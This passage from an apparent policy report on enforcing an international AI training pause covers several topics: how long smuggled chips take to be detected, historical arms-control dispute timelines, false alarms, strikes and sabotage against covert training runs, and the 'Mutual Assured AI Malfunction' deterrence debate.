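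Chip smuggling offers some empirical evidence on how long detection takes. The United States has restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, and journalists, researchers and prosecutors have been trying to uncover the chips smuggled there. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (April 2026) estimates that smugglers brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents into China through 2025, with a median of 660,000. Indictments and investigative reporting cover nearly 300,000 of them.

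Epoch AI's median estimate is more than six times the larger stock in the reference case. But the chips have many owners, and the estimate doesn't mean that any one of them could assemble 100,000 in one place.

Several investigations give a rough idea of how long smuggling takes to become public:

- According to the congressional testimony of Gregory Allen, people in the industry described large-scale H100 smuggling as under way by early 2024. In the middle of that year, the news site The Information reported on eight smuggling networks, each with evidence of deals worth more than $100 million.
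- C4ADS, a nonprofit that investigates illicit trade, helped The New York Times to identify 12 Chinese organisations with links to the state that had bought restricted chips. The story appeared in August 2024, almost two years after the restrictions began.
- CNAS (2025), a think tank, searched Chinese online marketplaces and found listings that implied a stock of around 100,000 H100s in December 2024. It published the figure the following June and called the data patchy and probably unreliable.
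- C4ADS's *AI Chips Fact Sheet* (2026), released in July, analyses Chinese procurement contracts from July 2025 to January 2026. In September, C4ADS (2026) put the purchases by universities and research institutions in that period at 56 or more restricted chips, worth $1.7 million.
- An analysis from September 2026, listed in Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, found signs in trade statistics for 2024 and 2025 that smugglers had moved more than $3 billion of chips through Malaysia.

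| Evidence | When the activity took place | When it became public | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interviews with smugglers | From early 2024 | Mid-2024 | A few months |
| Purchases by organisations linked to the state | After October 2022 | August 2024 | Up to 22 months |
| Online listings | December 2024 | June 2025 | 6 months |
| Procurement contracts | July 2025 to January 2026 | July 2026 | 6–12 months |
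| Trade statistics | 2024 and 2025 | September 2026 | 9–32 months |

Even the shortest of these delays is longer than the 29-day run, and most are about as long as the 289-day run or longer. If a covert project took that long to discover, the partners would usually be too late to stop the 29-day run, even if the first evidence dated from the start of the 180-day preparation.

Epoch AI's figures also allow a rough estimate of the detection rate. If smugglers shipped chips evenly over 2024 and 2025, the average chip had been in China for about 16 months when Epoch AI published its report. On the median estimate, about 45% of the smuggled capacity had been detected by then, which implies a detection rate of about 4% a month. The earlier examples assumed 10%. Using 4% instead lowers the chance of stopping the 289-day run in time from 53% to about 25%, assuming a 60-day response and no detection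 during preparation.

This estimate is very uncertain. If smugglers moved 1.6 million H100-equivalents, the rate is only about 1.3% a month, whereas if they moved 290,000, investigators have already traced almost all of them. It also measures how quickly smuggled shipments are discovered, which is easier than finding where the chips are now. A prosecutor can prove that a server left a warehouse in Malaysia without knowing which building in China it ended up in.

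Partners in an agreement should be able to detect smuggling faster than this. Intelligence agencies may have known about some of the shipments long before the public did, and investigators take time to write up and publish their findings. A treaty would also provide registers and inspections that make missing chips easier to notice. But the table includes only smuggling that someone eventually discovered. Smuggling that nobody has noticed yet will have longer delays, so the average delay for all smuggling must be longer than the average in the table.

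Inspections can fail too, particularly if the violator knows they are coming. Allen describes smugglers who had already sent servers to China when they learned of an inspection. They copied the servers' serial numbers and put them on other servers for the inspectors to find. Shavit's inspectors would be harder to fool, because they would read the number from the chip itself and check for tampering. But these checks would not help with chips that were never registered.

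Some evidence would be open to dispute even if it arrived early. In the Malaysian case, China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia over the two years, while Malaysia recorded $0.6 billion of exports to China. Epoch AI describes the difference as consistent with smuggling. A government accused on the basis of such figures could blame accounting errors, and its training run would continue while the partners argued about whether the evidence was credible.

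## How long states have taken to act on detected violations

A dispute over evidence delays the response while the violator's chips keep running. In *After Detection—What?* (1961), Fred Iklé, who later ran the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, warned that people who designed arms control agreements worried a lot about detecting violations but too little about what would follow. A government that expects its rivals to catch it may still cheat if it thinks it can talk them out of responding, evade their response or tolerate it.

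Brad Roberts's *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"* (2001) reviews the military reactions Iklé considered. Restorative measures return the injured country to where it would have been without the agreement, for example by resuming its own nuclear tests. Iklé thought these were a weak deterrent, because a cheater who is caught loses only the advantage gained by cheating. Punitive measures, such as a large arms build-up, leave the cheater worse off than before, but the injured country has to pay for them and accept a more dangerous rivalry.

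If one party to an AI pause broke it, its partners could respond by restarting their own large training runs, which might eventually offset the violator's lead. But if they had paused because they feared losing control of powerful AI, restarting would only add to the danger. They would instead need to stop the covert run quickly.

### The stages of a response

Between the first credible sign and the end of the violation, governments have to get through five stages:

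1. **Confirming.** They check that the sign is real, for example with more satellite images or an inspection.
2. **Attributing.** They work out who is responsible. A missile on a Russian test range has an obvious owner, but a warehouse full of chips could belong to a ministry, a company or a foreign tenant.
3. **Persuading allies.** Sanctions leak if other countries keep trading, and other governments may not trust the evidence.
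4. **Deciding.** Leaders choose a response and accept its risks.
5. **Acting.** The response takes effect and the violation stops.

The first four stages make up decision time, and the last is action time. The stages often overlap, and a new explanation from the accused state can restart the process from the first stage.

### Five disputes that lasted for years

**The Krasnoyarsk radar.** In July 1983 a US satellite photographed a huge radar under construction in Siberia. The Soviet Union had been building it for several years by then, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Soviet Radar Site--Arms Issue Symbol*. The 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty allowed early-warning radars only on the edge of a country, facing outwards, because one further inland could help run a national missile defence.

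President Reagan told Congress in January 1984 that the radar "almost certainly" broke the treaty (Reagan Library, 1984), and dropped the "almost" in February 1985 (Reagan Library, 1985). The Soviet Union insisted the radar was for tracking objects in space, which the treaty allowed. It stopped construction in October 1987, and in July 1988 offered to dismantle the radar if the United States committed to the treaty for another nine or ten years (Los Angeles Times, *Kremlin Offers to Dismantle Radar Facility*). It dropped its conditions in September 1989, but did not begin dismantling the radar until May 1990 (Los Angeles Times, *Big Radar Station Being Dismantled*, 1990).

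The Intermediate-Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty of 1987 banned ground-launched missiles with ranges of 500 to 5,500 km. *Director of National Intelligence Daniel Coats on Russia's INF Treaty Violation* explains how Russia disguised its tests of one such missile, the 9M729. Russia fired it over long distances from a fixed launcher, which was legal for a missile meant for ships or aircraft, and over short distances from a mobile launcher. Each test looked permissible, but together they let Russia develop a mobile missile with a banned range.

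The Congressional Research Service's *Russian Compliance with the Intermediate Range Nuclear Forces (INF) Treaty* dates the first US concerns to 2008 and the formal finding of a violation to July 2014. Russia apparently deployed the missile in December 2016. NATO's foreign ministers did not declare a "material breach" until December 2018, when the United States gave Russia 60 days to comply. Germany and other allies had pressed for one last attempt at diplomacy (The Moscow Times, *U.S. Issues 60-Day Ultimatum for Russia to Comply With Nuclear Treaty*, 2018). The White House counted more than 30 meetings between the two countries over nearly six years. The treaty ended in August 2019, and Russia kept the missiles.

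**Iran's undeclared enrichment.** In August 2002 an Iranian opposition group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz. Commercial satellite photographs confirmed it by December (Wisconsin Project, *Iran Nuclear Milestones*). Iran agreed with three European countries in November 2004 to suspend enrichment, but nine months later it resumed a step that precedes enrichment. The IAEA found Iran in breach in September 2005 (BBC, *Profile*). In mid-November 2006 Iran was still planning to install 3,000 centrifuges by March 2007. The UN first imposed sanctions on 23 December 2006 (chronology on the blog Wolf Howling).

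The IAEA's *Fact Sheet on DPRK Nuclear Safeguards* (2002) reports that inspections in North Korea, which began in May 1992, soon pointed to undeclared plutonium. American satellite images also showed two undeclared buildings, which North Korea had tried to disguise with trees and other camouflage (United Nations). On 9 February 1993, after months of talks, the IAEA demanded a special inspection. North Korea refused, and the agency's board found it in breach on 1 April.

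The Security Council twice called on North Korea to cooperate, but in May 1994 North Korea unloaded its reactor in a way that prevented inspectors from reconstructing the fuel's history. Former US president Jimmy Carter visited in June. In October, North Korea agreed to freeze its plutonium facilities in return for new power reactors, and the freeze lasted eight years.

**The Soviet biological weapons programme.** An anthrax outbreak in Sverdlovsk in April 1979 gave the West an early clue that the Soviet Union was violating the Biological Weapons Convention. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. Reagan formally concluded in a 1984 report that the programme existed, and Russian president Boris Yeltsin admitted it in 1992. Russia, Britain and the United States then set up a joint process to end it, but Roberts wrote in 2001 that doubts about Russian compliance remained.

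The table counts from one calendar month to the other.

| Case | First evidence | Formal finding | Months to finding | Remedy | Months to remedy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Krasnoyarsk radar | July 1983 | February 1985 | 19 | Construction stopped, October 1987 | 51 |
| | | | | Dismantling began, May 1990 | 82 |
| 9M729 missile | 2008 | July 2014 | 67–78 | None by August 2019 | More than 128 |
| Iranian enrichment | August 2002 | September 2005 | 37 | Temporary suspension, November 2004 | 27 |
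| | | | | First UN sanctions, December 2006 | 52 |
| North Korean plutonium | May 1992 | April 1993 | 11 | Freeze, October 1994 | 29 |
| Soviet biological weapons | April 1979 | January 1984 | 57 | Admission in 1992, end never confirmed | About 13 years to the admission |

In the three cases where the activity stopped, at least for a while, it was because the accused state agreed to suspend it. None of these suspensions required the state to admit a violation. The Soviet Union was still denying the violation nine months after it stopped building the radar, and Iran suspended enrichment almost a year before the IAEA's formal finding.

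### Two crises that took weeks

Governments can move much faster. On 14 October 1962, an American spy plane photographed Soviet nuclear missile sites in Cuba. Analysts identified the missiles the next day, and President Kennedy learned of them on 16 October. He took six days to decide on a response, announcing a naval blockade on 22 October. The Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, agreed to withdraw the missiles on 28 October, two weeks after the plane photographed them.

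The other fast case is Syria. On 21 August 2013, a nerve gas attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus. The United States publicly blamed the Syrian government on 30 August and threatened air strikes. By 14 September, 24 days after the attack, the United States and Russia had agreed on a plan to remove Syria's chemical weapons. Removing the declared chemicals took until June 2014. International investigators later blamed the government for another nerve gas attack, in 2017, so it probably hadn't given everything up.

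Both response times are measured from a late starting point, however. Cuban refugees had been reporting missiles for weeks before the spy plane's flight, and the United States had concluded by June 2013 that Syria had used chemical weapons on a small scale. The two governments responded quickly to evidence they could no longer ignore, but not to the earliest signs. Neither case was a typical treaty dispute, since no arms control treaty barred the missiles from Cuba and Syria had not yet joined the Chemical Weapons Convention.

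### Why some responses were faster

Even good photographs may not prove a violation. The United States had clear images of the Soviet radar at Krasnoyarsk, but the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed large radars for tracking objects in space, so the two countries argued about the radar's purpose. The Federation of American Scientists wrote in 1984 that the dispute came down to interpreting intent. It was harder to claim an innocent purpose for the missiles in Cuba.

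A large data centre is more like the radar, because its owner can say that it runs finished models or forecasts the weather. The MIRI draft avoids much of the argument over a data centre's use by requiring clusters to be declared, so the partners would only have to prove that the chips exist.

Kennedy also had a deadline, because his advisers expected some of the missiles to be ready to fire within days. In the radar dispute, by contrast, the head of the US arms control agency said Soviet violations had not yet harmed American security. US Defense Secretary James Mattis similarly thought the 9M729 gave Russia no significant military advantage. Governments are reluctant to take a large risk now over a danger they expect to grow slowly.

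Secrecy slowed the missile dispute. Coats says Russia kept asking for more information to work out how the United States had detected the violation. The United States did not publish the missile's name until late 2017, more than three years after its formal finding, and Russia admitted the missile existed only after that. Kennedy's government, by contrast, showed its photographs to the UN Security Council within eleven days of taking them. Evidence of a covert training run might come from one employee or a hacked network, and publishing it could expose the source.

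The consequences of acting also affect how quickly states respond. In July 1988, five years after the satellite photographed the radar, US agencies split three to two in favour of calling it a material breach (Los Angeles Times, *Accuse Soviets of ABM Breach, Reagan Urged*, 1988). The Joint Chiefs of Staff and the State Department opposed this because of the unsettled atmosphere that would follow (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Radar Imperils ABM Pact, U.S. Says*). A declassified paper released by the National Reconnaissance Office calls the threat to cancel a treaty almost empty, because governments put so much work into getting one. An AI agreement would have the same weakness, and cancelling it would free every country to train, including the violator.

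Finally, the violating state has to accept blame. An internal Soviet note from December 1986, published by George Washington University, states that the Krasnoyarsk radar contradicted the treaty, but the government took almost three more years to admit this publicly. The Soviets chose the illegal site because a legal one in the far north would have been much harder and more expensive to build on, as Michael Krepon explains in Arms Control Wonk's *Krasnoyarsk* (2019). By the time Soviet leaders wanted a new arms treaty, one ambassador was describing the dispute as a matter of "face" (Los Angeles Times, *Soviet Academy Gets Disputed Radar Post*).

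American officials looked for a way to make it easier for the Soviet Union to concede. The U.S. State Department's *Next Steps on Resolving Krasnoyarsk* includes an option for the Soviet Union to dismantle the radar, reuse what it could, and join the United States in a statement on the treaty. Kennedy also made a concession during the Cuban missile crisis when he privately promised to remove American missiles from Turkey.

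### What the sample can support

The median time from first evidence to formal finding in the five slow cases is 37 months. This is not a sound forecast for AI, because five cases are very few and these are famous partly because they took so long.

Many smaller disputes ended quietly. The United States and the Soviet Union discussed complaints under their nuclear treaties in a private commission. Time's *Questions About Soviet Cheating* reports that, before Reagan took office, the Soviets either explained or stopped the practices the United States challenged. Reagan's officials thought this record was too flattering because they believed earlier administrations had settled some complaints by accepting the violation. Including these smaller disputes would probably lower the median.

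The table also omits violations that nobody detected. They have no response time, so they can't change the median, but they may differ from the detected ones. A violator that hides its work well probably also leaves evidence that is harder to confirm when it surfaces, which would slow the response.

Governments also chose how long to take in the slow cases, and they may have taken much longer than they needed. A radar takes years to build, so a slow response could still succeed. American analysts had expected the Krasnoyarsk radar to start working in 1987, but construction stopped that October, and American visitors found the buildings empty. The response took 51 months and still came before the radar could do any harm.

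The slow development of these threats only partly explains why states took so long to act. Russia deployed its missile 29 months after the formal finding against it, and North Korea unloaded its reactor 13 months after the one against it. Both governments took advantage of the time spent on diplomacy. Roberts finds few cases in which anyone restored compliance without a change of regime.

A range describes the sample better than an average. Governments can get a violator to agree to stop in two to four weeks when they see an emergency, but there is no obvious upper limit on how long it can take when they don't.

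### The same delays applied to a training run

The next table shows how late the first credible sign could appear and still leave the partners time to stop the reference run before it ends.

| Response time | Based on | 100,000 chips (29 days) | 10,000 chips (289 days) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | Cuba | Day 15 of training | Day 275 |
| 24 days | Syria, to the agreement | Day 5 | Day 265 |
| 60 days | Assumption in the earlier examples | A month before training | Day 229 |
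| 11 months | North Korea, to the finding only | 10 months before training | 6 weeks before training |
| 29 months | North Korea, to the freeze | 28 months before training | 20 months before training |
| 51 months | Krasnoyarsk, to the halt in construction | 50 months before training | 42 months before training |

The 60-day assumption is therefore optimistic for an ordinary treaty dispute and cautious for a crisis. At the pace of the ordinary disputes, the partners would act too late to stop even the slower training run unless they had found the project long before training began. Even with 180 days of preparation before training, the quickest of the five remedies, Iran's temporary suspension after 27 months, would come too late for either run.

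Responding as quickly as in the Cuban crisis would not help much without better detection. If the partners have a one-in-ten chance of detecting a hidden run each month, cutting the response from 60 days to 14 raises the chance of stopping the 289-day run from 53% to about 60%. For the 29-day run, the chance rises from zero to only 5%. But if instruments at a declared site detected the 29-day run on day three, a 14-day response would stop it on day 17.

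These comparisons assume that the partners lose once the training run finishes. If the violator needs a whole research programme, the partners have more time. They may not know which case they face, and that uncertainty could delay their decision.

### Procedures that could shorten a decision

Most proposals would settle as much as possible before a dispute begins. In the MIRI draft, Scher and colleagues put the United States and China on an Executive Council that could add other powerful states later, and they keep it small because fewer parties can agree on changes faster. The coalition would use challenge inspections, in which inspectors visit a suspected site at another party's request, and would start enforcement with diplomacy, sanctions and visa bans before escalating.

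The council would work best against a country other than the United States or China. If either accused the other, the accused would make up half of the original council. The draft partly allows for this by supporting each country's own efforts to verify compliance. Sanctions are also a poor match for a short training run, because they have to do harm before they change anyone's mind.

Even inspectors with a right to inspect need the state's permission to enter. The IAEA had a right to special inspections in North Korea, but 51 days passed between its demand for access to two sites and the finding of a breach, and inspectors never entered either site. A better rule would give the accused state a fixed time to admit inspectors, perhaps 72 hours, and treat refusal itself as a breach. Nobody would then have to prove what was in the building before moving to the next step.

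*Proving the Negative* (Daley, 2026) describes a US-Chinese agreement in which a joint technical body compares records of chip use with inventories and asks for access when they don't match. The two governments would agree in advance on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. This could considerably shorten the time needed to decide on a response, since officials would apply an existing rule instead of inventing a policy during a crisis.

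American officials resisted the term "material breach" because of the consequences attached to it. A rule that attaches automatic, severe penalties to a finding can fail for the same reason, because officials might hold out for stronger evidence before making the finding. Milder first steps would make them less reluctant.

Miles Brundage's *Iran and the opportunities and limits of an "IAEA for AI"* gives another reason not to expect too much from procedures. Governments largely agreed on what the IAEA had found in Iran, but they disagreed about whether Iran had decided to build a weapon, which inspections could not easily settle. The crisis still ended in military strikes. Brundage thinks some important AI developments could conceivably take only hours or minutes, too fast for any council to respond. He suggests that trusted AI auditors might help inspectors keep up, although nobody knows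 how well that would work.

#### Switching off the chips during a dispute

An agreement could also require the accused state to power down the disputed chips while inspectors investigate, so that stopping the run doesn't depend on proving a violation. If the chips are off within three days of a challenge, the response time is three days, even if the dispute over their use lasts a year. The suspensions at Krasnoyarsk, in Iran and in North Korea worked in much the same way, but governments had to negotiate each one from scratch.

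Shutting down the chips would be fairly cheap for an innocent owner. Spread over five years, the roughly $3.1 billion cost of 100,000 chips comes to $1.7 million a day, or $24 million for a two-week shutdown. Lost business could cost several times more, but the partners could promise compensation if they found no violation.

Inspectors could check the shutdown at the power supply, or from outside if the site is large enough for its heat to be visible. They would also have to make sure that the owner had not copied a checkpoint to another site, where the run could resume. A government that denies having a hidden site won't agree to switch it off, and although its partners would learn something from the refusal, the chips would keep running.

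### Acting on a false alarm

Faster decisions leave less time to discover a mistake. Suppose the partners examine 1,000 suspicious buildings, ten of which contain a covert run. Their first check flags 90% of the buildings with covert runs and 5% of the innocent ones. It therefore flags nine buildings with covert runs and about 50 innocent ones, so only about 15% of the flagged buildings contain a covert run.

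| Independent checks passed | Covert runs still flagged | Innocent buildings still flagged | Chance that an alarm is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 50 | 15% |
| 2 | 8 | 2.5 | 77% |
| 3 | 7 | 0.1 | 98% |

If each check takes ten days, the partners need 30 days to be 98% sure, and the training run on 100,000 chips is over by then. They also miss more than a quarter of real violations. Doing the checks at the same time would save 20 days, provided they rely on different kinds of evidence.

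The strategist Thomas Schelling described the same problem for nuclear forces, in a passage reprinted on the blog Isegoria. A force that can react within fifteen minutes may deter an attack very well, but it gives its owner an awful choice whenever a warning is uncertain. He pointed out that forces able to survive an attack need less warning. Similarly, anything that makes a covert run less dangerous or much slower lets the partners in an AI agreement wait for another check.

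A wrong accusation also slows the response to the next one. In a 1984 report, Reagan correctly accused the Soviet Union of having a biological weapons programme, but he also claimed that it had helped to use toxins in Laos, Cambodia and Afghanistan. Many allies never believed the claim about the toxins, known as "yellow rain", and Roberts says it led them to doubt American evidence in general. The United States further damaged its credibility in 1998 by bombing a pharmaceutical factory in Sudan on disputed evidence that it was making chemical weapons. Roberts adds that some allies probably found it more convenient to argue about evidence than to join in penalties.

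The partners can reduce these risks by matching each step to the strength of the evidence. A 15% chance of a covert run could justify a request for access and a short, compensated power-down, because both are easy to reverse. Sanctions would require stronger evidence, and an attack on the site would require even stronger evidence. A rival could abuse even the mild steps by repeatedly challenging sites it knew were compliant, so an agreement would probably have to limit the number of challenges each year. That limit would be hard to negotiate. Daley recalls that in early 1963 the Soviet Union was offering three inspections a year to verify a complete ban on nuclear tests, while the United States wanted seven. They never agreed on a number, and the treaty they signed that year left underground tests legal.

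## Sabotage and military strikes during a covert run

A violator that refuses inspections can keep training while the other parties to the treaty negotiate, and ordinary treaty disputes have lasted for years. The other parties may then consider military strikes or covert sabotage.

The deadline determines what an attack must achieve. If the partners only need more time to negotiate, interrupting the run may be enough. To prevent this run and later ones, they have to destroy the chips. If a useful copy of the weights has already left the site, they would have to find and erase every copy, which an attack on the site can't do.

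### How an attack changes the finish date

Suppose a run would have lasted T days. On day a, an attack destroys a share f of the chips and stops the others for d days. The remaining work then has to run on fewer chips:

new finish date = a + d + (T − a) / (1 − f)

If the attack destroys every chip, the run can't finish until the violator replaces them. The table assumes that replacement takes 180 days, like the preparation in the earlier examples, and that the attack comes about halfway through the run.

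| Effect of the attack | 100,000 chips, attack on day 14 | 10,000 chips, attack on day 145 |
|---|---|---|
| No attack | Day 29 | Day 289 |
| All chips stop for 30 days | Day 59 | Day 319 |
| Half the chips lost | Day 44 | Day 433 |
| Half lost, the rest stop for 30 days | Day 74 | Day 463 |
| All lost, but a saved copy of the weights survives | Day 209 | Day 469 |
| All lost, and no copy survives | Day 223 | Day 614 |
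| All lost and never replaced | Never | Never |

Destroying half the chips doubles a run's remaining time. This adds almost five months with the smaller stock but only 15 days with the larger one, or four days if the attack comes on day 25. A 30-day power failure would therefore delay the larger stock's run more than destroying half its chips.

Damage to part of a building can stop all the chips inside, because they share power, cooling and network equipment. But a violator that has spread its chips over eight sites loses much less from one attack. Destroying one site halfway through the 434-day run would delay completion by about a month.

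The delay also shrinks if algorithms improve while the violator rebuilds. Suppose the partners destroy all 10,000 chips and every copy on day 145, and the violator has new chips on day 325. If algorithms improve sixfold a year, a new run for the same capability would take 59 days and finish on day 384. The attack would delay the violator by about three months, rather than the eleven in the table.

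Covert sabotage could instead slow a run while governments decide what to do. If the partners find the larger site on day 5 and need 60 days to respond, 24 days of training remain. To stretch those 24 days to 60, saboteurs would have to keep the chips idle 60% of the time without being caught and shut out, which seems hard to sustain for two months.

### Attacks on nuclear programmes

Four attacks on nuclear programmes give some idea of how long governments take to use force, and how much delay it achieves.

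| Target | Evidence | Attack | Interval | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak reactor, Iraq | Public sale by France, mid-1970s | June 1981 | About 5 years | Never rebuilt, but a secret programme followed |
| Al Kibar reactor, Syria | Photographs, March 2007 | September 2007 | 6 months | Never rebuilt |
| Natanz enrichment plant, Iran (Stuxnet) | Public revelation, August 2002 | 2009–2010 | About 7 years | Estimates from almost no delay to about 2 years |
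| Fordow enrichment plant, Iran | Public revelation, September 2009 | June 2025 | Almost 16 years | Estimates from months to years |

Israel bombed Iraq's Osirak reactor before it started operating, about eight months after the Israeli cabinet had approved an attack. Iraq then expanded a secret effort to enrich uranium, which inspectors uncovered only after the 1991 Gulf War. Scholars still disagree about whether the raid delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to build one.

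Al Kibar is the most encouraging case for the partners. Israeli intelligence obtained photographs showing a nearly finished reactor, and Israeli aircraft destroyed it six months later. Syria cleared the site and did not rebuild. But even if evidence of a covert run appeared on its first day, an attack six months later would come five months after a run on the larger stock had finished. A run on the smaller stock would be more than 60% complete.

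Both reactors were also easier targets than a training run in one respect. Israel could attack before either had produced any plutonium, whereas the owner of a training run can copy its weights as soon as the run saves its first checkpoint.

Stuxnet, a computer worm widely attributed to the United States and Israel, destroyed centrifuges at Natanz. David Abecassis, in MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025), notes that the worm probably affected only 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. If similar sabotage destroyed 11% of a violator's chips at the start of training, the run on 10,000 chips would take 325 days instead of 289, and the run on 100,000 would take about 32 instead of 29.

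Abecassis expects a worm to do no better against AI chips. The chips may differ in design and belong to different operators, and staff who noticed the damage could stop it spreading by switching off the power. Corruption of the training itself could also be caught and contained, because developers track a model's performance closely and can return to a checkpoint from before the sabotage. The violator would lose only the work done since then.

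The attacks on Iran in June 2025 were much larger. Israel began bombing on 13 June, and the United States struck Natanz, Fordow and a site near Isfahan on 22 June. President Trump said the enrichment plants were "obliterated", but a preliminary US Defense Intelligence Agency assessment, leaked within days, estimated a delay of only a few months. The CIA director said key facilities would take years to rebuild, and the Pentagon later estimated a delay of one to two years. The head of the IAEA thought Iran could be enriching some uranium again within months.

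These estimates partly measure different things, since rebuilding a large plant takes longer than running a few surviving centrifuges elsewhere. Inspectors also lost track of about 440 kg of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for around ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. A hidden copy of a covert AI project's weights would create the same uncertainty, except that the violator could make more copies.

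The long intervals in the table overstate how long an attack has to take, since governments spent most of that time on diplomacy or chose to wait. Israel was able to attack Iran a day after the IAEA's board found the country in breach of its obligations because it had prepared for years to strike sites it already knew about. For a newly discovered data centre, at least some of that preparation would have to happen after the discovery.

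### Attacks on data centres in 2026

In early March 2026, Iranian drones struck Amazon Web Services (AWS) data centres in Bahrain and the United Arab Emirates (UAE). The attacks damaged the buildings and cut their power, and water used to fight the fires caused more damage. *AWS ‘Unable To Restore’ Data Centers Hit By Iran Strikes* (Haranas, 2026) reports that the Bahrain sites were still effectively offline in mid-September, and that AWS had concluded it could not recover data held only in one of its three UAE zones.

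Six months is much longer than the 30-day interruption in the table. AWS had no date for restoring service, according to Tom's Hardware's *AWS tells clients to abandon Middle East data centers*. Yet Haranas reports that most customers resumed work in other regions, using backups or data they could still copy. A violator with a saved copy and a second site could recover in the same way, although spare capacity would be much harder to find for training than for ordinary websites.

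Data centres also became regular targets in the war between Russia and Ukraine:

- A Russian ballistic missile destroyed the equipment and infrastructure of a data centre belonging to the Ukrainian company Datagroup on 19 October. The company said it could not restore operations there (The New Voice of Ukraine's *Overnight Russian missile strike destroys major telecom data center* (2026)).
- Ukrainian drones struck a 63-megawatt site in Kaluga, Russia's largest data centre, for the second time in two days. The attack knocked several parts of the campus offline, according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukrainian drones strike largest data center in Russia*.
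- DCD's *Third strike on Yandex data center in Russia* reports another drone attack, on a site in Vladimir belonging to the technology company Yandex.

Fortune's *This effectively sets Russia far behind in the AI race* (2026) describes disruption to key services after drones hit three Russian data centres. CNA's *Ukrainian drones hit Russia's top data centre in attack on AI ambitions* (2026) describes a mid-October attack as one of a longer series.

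The Kaluga site draws enough power for roughly 50,000 H100s, so it falls between the two stocks in the reference case. Ukraine hit it despite its size, but the first attack evidently left enough standing for Ukraine to strike again. Partners who wanted to be sure of stopping a run might likewise need several attacks, with time in between to assess the damage.

These attacks are weak evidence of how quickly the partners could act against a covert run. The attackers already knew where the buildings were and had decided to use force because they were at war. A government at peace would have to find the site and then accept the risk of starting a war.

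A state that struck a site in a city would also have to accept civilian deaths. TechSpot's *Russia targets Ukraine's data centers* (2026) reports that Russian attacks cut off internet access for 100,000 households. One of the attacks, on a Kyiv district on 25 September, killed at least three people and injured seven. A violator could try to deter a strike by hiding its chips among homes or beneath a hospital.

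Burying a data centre is another defence. The UAE is already considering underground sites, according to Tom's Hardware. Burying 2,900 Rubin chips would be easier than burying the 100,000 H100s they could replace.

### Mutual Assured AI Malfunction

Some strategists think the threat of sabotage could restrain AI development even without a treaty. In March 2025, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang called this dynamic Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). They predict that if one state makes an aggressive bid to dominate others through AI, its rivals will sabotage the project before it succeeds. Knowing this, each state should hesitate to try.

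The name MAIM recalls mutual assured destruction, under which a nuclear attack brings nuclear retaliation. *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option* (Hendrycks and Khoja, 2025) explains that sabotage under MAIM would instead come before the rival gained its advantage. The sabotage would also escalate in steps, from spying and covert interference to open cyberattacks and military strikes, giving the rival a chance to stop at each step.

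Sabotage and military strikes can work only if rivals know which site to attack, recognise when the project becomes dangerous and act before it is too late, and a covert run makes each of these harder.

#### Finding the site

Wildeford and Delaney argue against MAIM in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, saying that developers could hide sites, spread training across several of them, or move it after an attack. Hendrycks and Khoja later replied to critics that frontier AI needs billions of dollars of hardware, in data centres too large and hot to hide easily underground.

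Hendrycks and Khoja's argument applies more strongly to a project trying to stay ahead of the whole world, which would probably need millions of chips, than to the reference run, which 10,000 chips can finish within a year. Rivals that could destroy every frontier data centre might still be unable to find the site of the reference run.

#### Recognising the danger

Hendrycks gives the example of thousands of AI systems doing fully automated AI research, which he and his co-authors call an intelligence recursion. Abecassis thinks this is a poor trigger for an attack. AI systems already help with research and may take over more of it gradually, so there may be no single moment that stands out. Training a model to program better also makes it more useful for AI research, whether or not its developer intended that.

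Rivals that look mainly at chips and buildings may also miss a breakthrough in algorithms. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) points to DeepSeek-R1, which surprised senior US officials in January 2025 because better algorithms had achieved more than the company's hardware suggested. The same focus on hardware may lead rivals to attack a country that is only building an ordinary cloud service.

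Hendrycks and colleagues want states to use the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections. Abecassis objects that this is circular, since the threat only works if rivals can already tell when a state has crossed the line. Hendrycks and Khoja answer that a threat can deter without an exact line. For example, US generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival seems willing to test how destructive it would have to be.

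A treaty that made undeclared clusters illegal would remove much of this problem, because nobody would have to judge what a model can do. Abecassis recommends a similar change to MAIM, tying threats to chip factories or large concentrations of chips instead of to advanced AI research. Governments could observe these earlier, but they would have to give up some of the benefits of advanced AI.

#### Acting soon enough

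Abecassis worries that automated research could produce superintelligence within days or weeks. Hendrycks and Khoja say that most projections give months to years, which they consider plenty of time for sabotage. Even if superintelligence is years away, the partners have only 29 days to stop the reference run on the larger stock.

States may also have reasons to attack too early. AI Frontiers describes a state that suspects its rival is close to a breakthrough but isn't sure. Waiting would give it better evidence but might leave it permanently dominated. The rival knows this and may attack first to protect its project. The pressure to attack early grows as the expected run gets shorter.

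#### Whether sabotage would be enough

Sabotage that only delays a project may not deter its owner. In simulations of an AI race that Abecassis has taken part in, the United States and China often sabotaged each other's projects. The sabotage slowed both countries, but he had not seen it halt AI development. He concedes that these games are a limited sample.

Researchers at RAND, a US think tank, raise a related objection that a state loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it might as well go ahead with the project. Hendrycks and Khoja discuss this objection. It applies particularly well to a covert run, because if the partners destroy only the hidden chips, the violator ends up roughly where it would have been if it had complied.

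Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the violator would still have to spend heavily on protecting its project, and that its refusal to back down would reveal its intentions. They add that powerful states could block the supply of advanced chips for months or years. Blocking the supply could matter more than the attack itself, because most of the delay after a total loss in the table is the 180 days needed to replace the chips. It would not help against a violator that had hidden a second stock of chips.

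The attacker also has to fear retaliation. Wildeford and Delaney recall that in 2018 the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons. China might prefer the risk of American dominance to the risk of nuclear retaliation. Hendrycks and Khoja expect attitudes to change once governments see how dangerous superintelligence is. They compare this to mutual assured destruction, which would have sounded absurd in 1930.

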